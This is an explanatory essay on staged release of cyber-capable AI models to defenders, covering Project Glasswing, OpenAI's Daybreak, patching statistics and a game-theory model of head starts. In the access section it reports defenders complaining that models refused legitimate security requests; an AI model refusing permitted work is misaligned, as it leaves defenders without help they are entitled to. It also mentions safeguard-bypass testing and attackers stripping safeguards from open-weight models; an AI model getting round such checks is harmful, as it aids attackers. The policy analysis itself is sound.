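Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to outside defenders on 7 April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Participants were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

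Anthropic set no date for a wider release, which depended on better safeguards. In May it said that no company yet had them. In June it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to CyberScoop. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. A week after this expansion, and nine weeks after the programme began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

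Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains. The original partners moved to a level called Specialized Access.

Partners made the quickest progress on their own software. According to the May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

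Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and progress there was slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the public figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The figures cover flaws of every severity, including some found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
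|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. Maintainers probably fixed more than that, since they sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, but a patch protects only the users who install it. Some of the reports may be mistaken, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the suspected flaws they checked.

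By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to slow down. By November, the models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Access to the model was therefore no longer the main thing delaying repairs.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also complained about repairs, and that complaint has held up fairly well. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calculated that five months into the programme only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer.

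His claim about the model is harder to reconcile with Mozilla's experience and with tests by UK AISI, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. As for trust, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it did not change the details. Once it has sent a report, it also publishes the flaw's estimated severity, but it does not name the program or the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends. Until then, outsiders have to take the rating on trust.

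Nobody knows how many of these repairs depended on restricted access. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is more than three times the number of open-source repairs in the table, but these customers were repairing their own code and did not need to wait for volunteers. The two counts may also include flaws of very different importance.

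### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released most of Astra's abilities quickly and the dangerous ones in stages. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Two days later, OpenAI began the release with a limited group of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Paying subscribers and outside software developers were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

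The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend that access to Daybreak Blue, the access level it recommends for most defenders, but gave no date.

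By late November it had done so only in part. OpenAI states in its guide to the programme that Daybreak Blue users still get Astra's standard safeguards unless their organisation also has approval for Daybreak Red, the more selective level. Individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI released Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The successor is stricter, because users must have Red switched on for each request. An independent researcher who expected to get access to Astra's full abilities in the autumn therefore still does not have it.

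OpenAI's clearest figures on repairs come from a different model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it offered to some Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's statement that the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and developed attacks for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. One account says the software's owners had patched all of them, while another says only that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential problems, at a total cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per problem. The difference matters because a prepared patch does not protect anyone until maintainers accept it.

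### A model of early access for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July 2026, is a mathematical model of how long such a head start should last. In it, a laboratory chooses when to release a new AI model, a defender tries to repair software flaws, and an attacker tries to exploit them. The laboratory can give the AI model to both sides at once, give it to the defender some weeks early, or withhold it from both.

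Each round lasts a week, and each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out. The patch then takes nine weeks to reach every computer. The attacker can attack every week after finding the flaw and writing an exploit, and can also work backwards from a patch once it is out. The estimated chance of finding a flaw each week is 22% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 31% with Mythos Preview. The chance of turning it into an exploit nearly doubles, from 14% to 26%, while the defender's chances of writing and testing a patch improve less.

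If a step has a 25% chance of success each week, it takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving out the route through the patch, gives these averages:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender sends out a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Neither, so both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

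The attacker is three weeks ahead of the defender when both have the new model and a week and a half behind when only the defender has it. Under public release, the defender finishes later because it has more steps to complete, even though it succeeds more often at most of them.

Landolt and colleagues then solved the full game for two flaws over 48 weeks. They measured losses in units of one week's attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. When both sides always had the newest model, the defender's losses fell only from 13.8 to 13.2 as models improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while attacks became more frequent. Giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks early cut the losses by about 3.5, or roughly a quarter. The laboratory was assumed to lose 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total, so it still gained overall.

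The weekly chances are estimates from a panel of five "experts", all of them GPT-5.1 playing different roles, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Landolt and colleagues gave the panel benchmark results and other evidence. When they varied the chances in line with the panel's disagreements, early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But five copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so the real uncertainty is greater.

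The result supports giving defenders a head start, but how long it should last is even less certain. The typical best period falls from 24 weeks to 12 when there is one flaw instead of two, and it also depends on the assumed loss from delay. The analysis assumes that the attacker cannot steal the new AI model or get a similar one from another company, and that the single defender always has access. In practice, about 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by June, and everyone else had to defend themselves without the model.

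### Who gets chosen

Selective access favours the companies that receive it. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies. Some sell security products, so early use of the model could help them win customers from firms that were left out. But the partners also maintain software used by billions of people, and a repair to Windows or Linux protects users who never had the model. If a developer chose partners by lottery, less software would probably get fixed.

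This reply is weaker when applied to countries. A Chinese bank benefits when someone repairs Linux, but not when an American company repairs its private systems. A recipient could also use the model to look for flaws in other people's software. China would have reason to see NATO's access as a military advantage, especially since Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. In pacing talks, a programme meant to protect the public could then look like preparation for an attack. Anthropic has said it will keep adding organisations outside the United States and has suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work. Such a body could offer the same help to maintainers in rival countries without giving them the model.

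Developers can also reduce favouritism by admitting more people. In April OpenAI extended its programme to thousands of individuals who had proved their identity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still complained that models refused their legitimate requests. Some security researchers say the limits leave them worse equipped than attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. They are right if the open-weight model is capable enough for the attack. But each extra person with full access is another possible source of leaks, and an attacker might need only a false identity to get in.

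### Whether caution is the real reason

A company could also delay a model because it lacks chips or wants to charge a few customers high prices, and then describe the delay as caution. Restricted access is good advertising too, because people assume a model too dangerous to release must be powerful. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so the people it calls trusted defenders are also its customers.

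A delay can be useful even when the company's motives are mixed. OpenAI also gave up some sales by holding Astra back, and a company that cares about money may well end a delay too early. Landolt and colleagues note that the laboratory in their model counts everything it loses by waiting, so it may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society.

Outsiders can judge the delay without knowing the developer's motive if the developer says in advance what would end it. Anthropic took a first step by making release conditional on better safeguards, but it did not define how good they had to be. In a stronger commitment, the developer would name the test, let an independent evaluator run it, and set a date by which it must either release the model or explain why not. The developer should also publish how many flaws have been fixed, as Anthropic does. If few are fixed during a long delay,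 the company has a weak case for extending it to help defenders.

### Repairing faster than the capability spreads

Staged release reduces harm only if defenders act before the capability reaches attackers, whether through public release, theft or a rival's model. For a single serious flaw, they often can. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch such a flaw, and Landolt and colleagues allow another nine weeks for users to install the patch. The total of eleven weeks is shorter than the roughly four months or more that open models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

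Defenders are much too slow to patch all the flaws. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported and did not know to be patched. Another month of restricted access would produce only about 100 more patches. Paying people to check reports and write patches, or patching the most widely used software first, would probably achieve more than a longer delay. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), but the fund consists of credits for using Claude and does not pay for maintainers' time.

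The hypothetical laboratory has an easier task with the thirty software flaws in its test, because it knows which programs contain them and has already begun to warn the maintainers. It could reasonably promise to publish its score and the test conditions in three months. If it then used the model to search thousands of other programs for flaws, it would need to find people to repair them before it could claim that further delay was protecting anyone.
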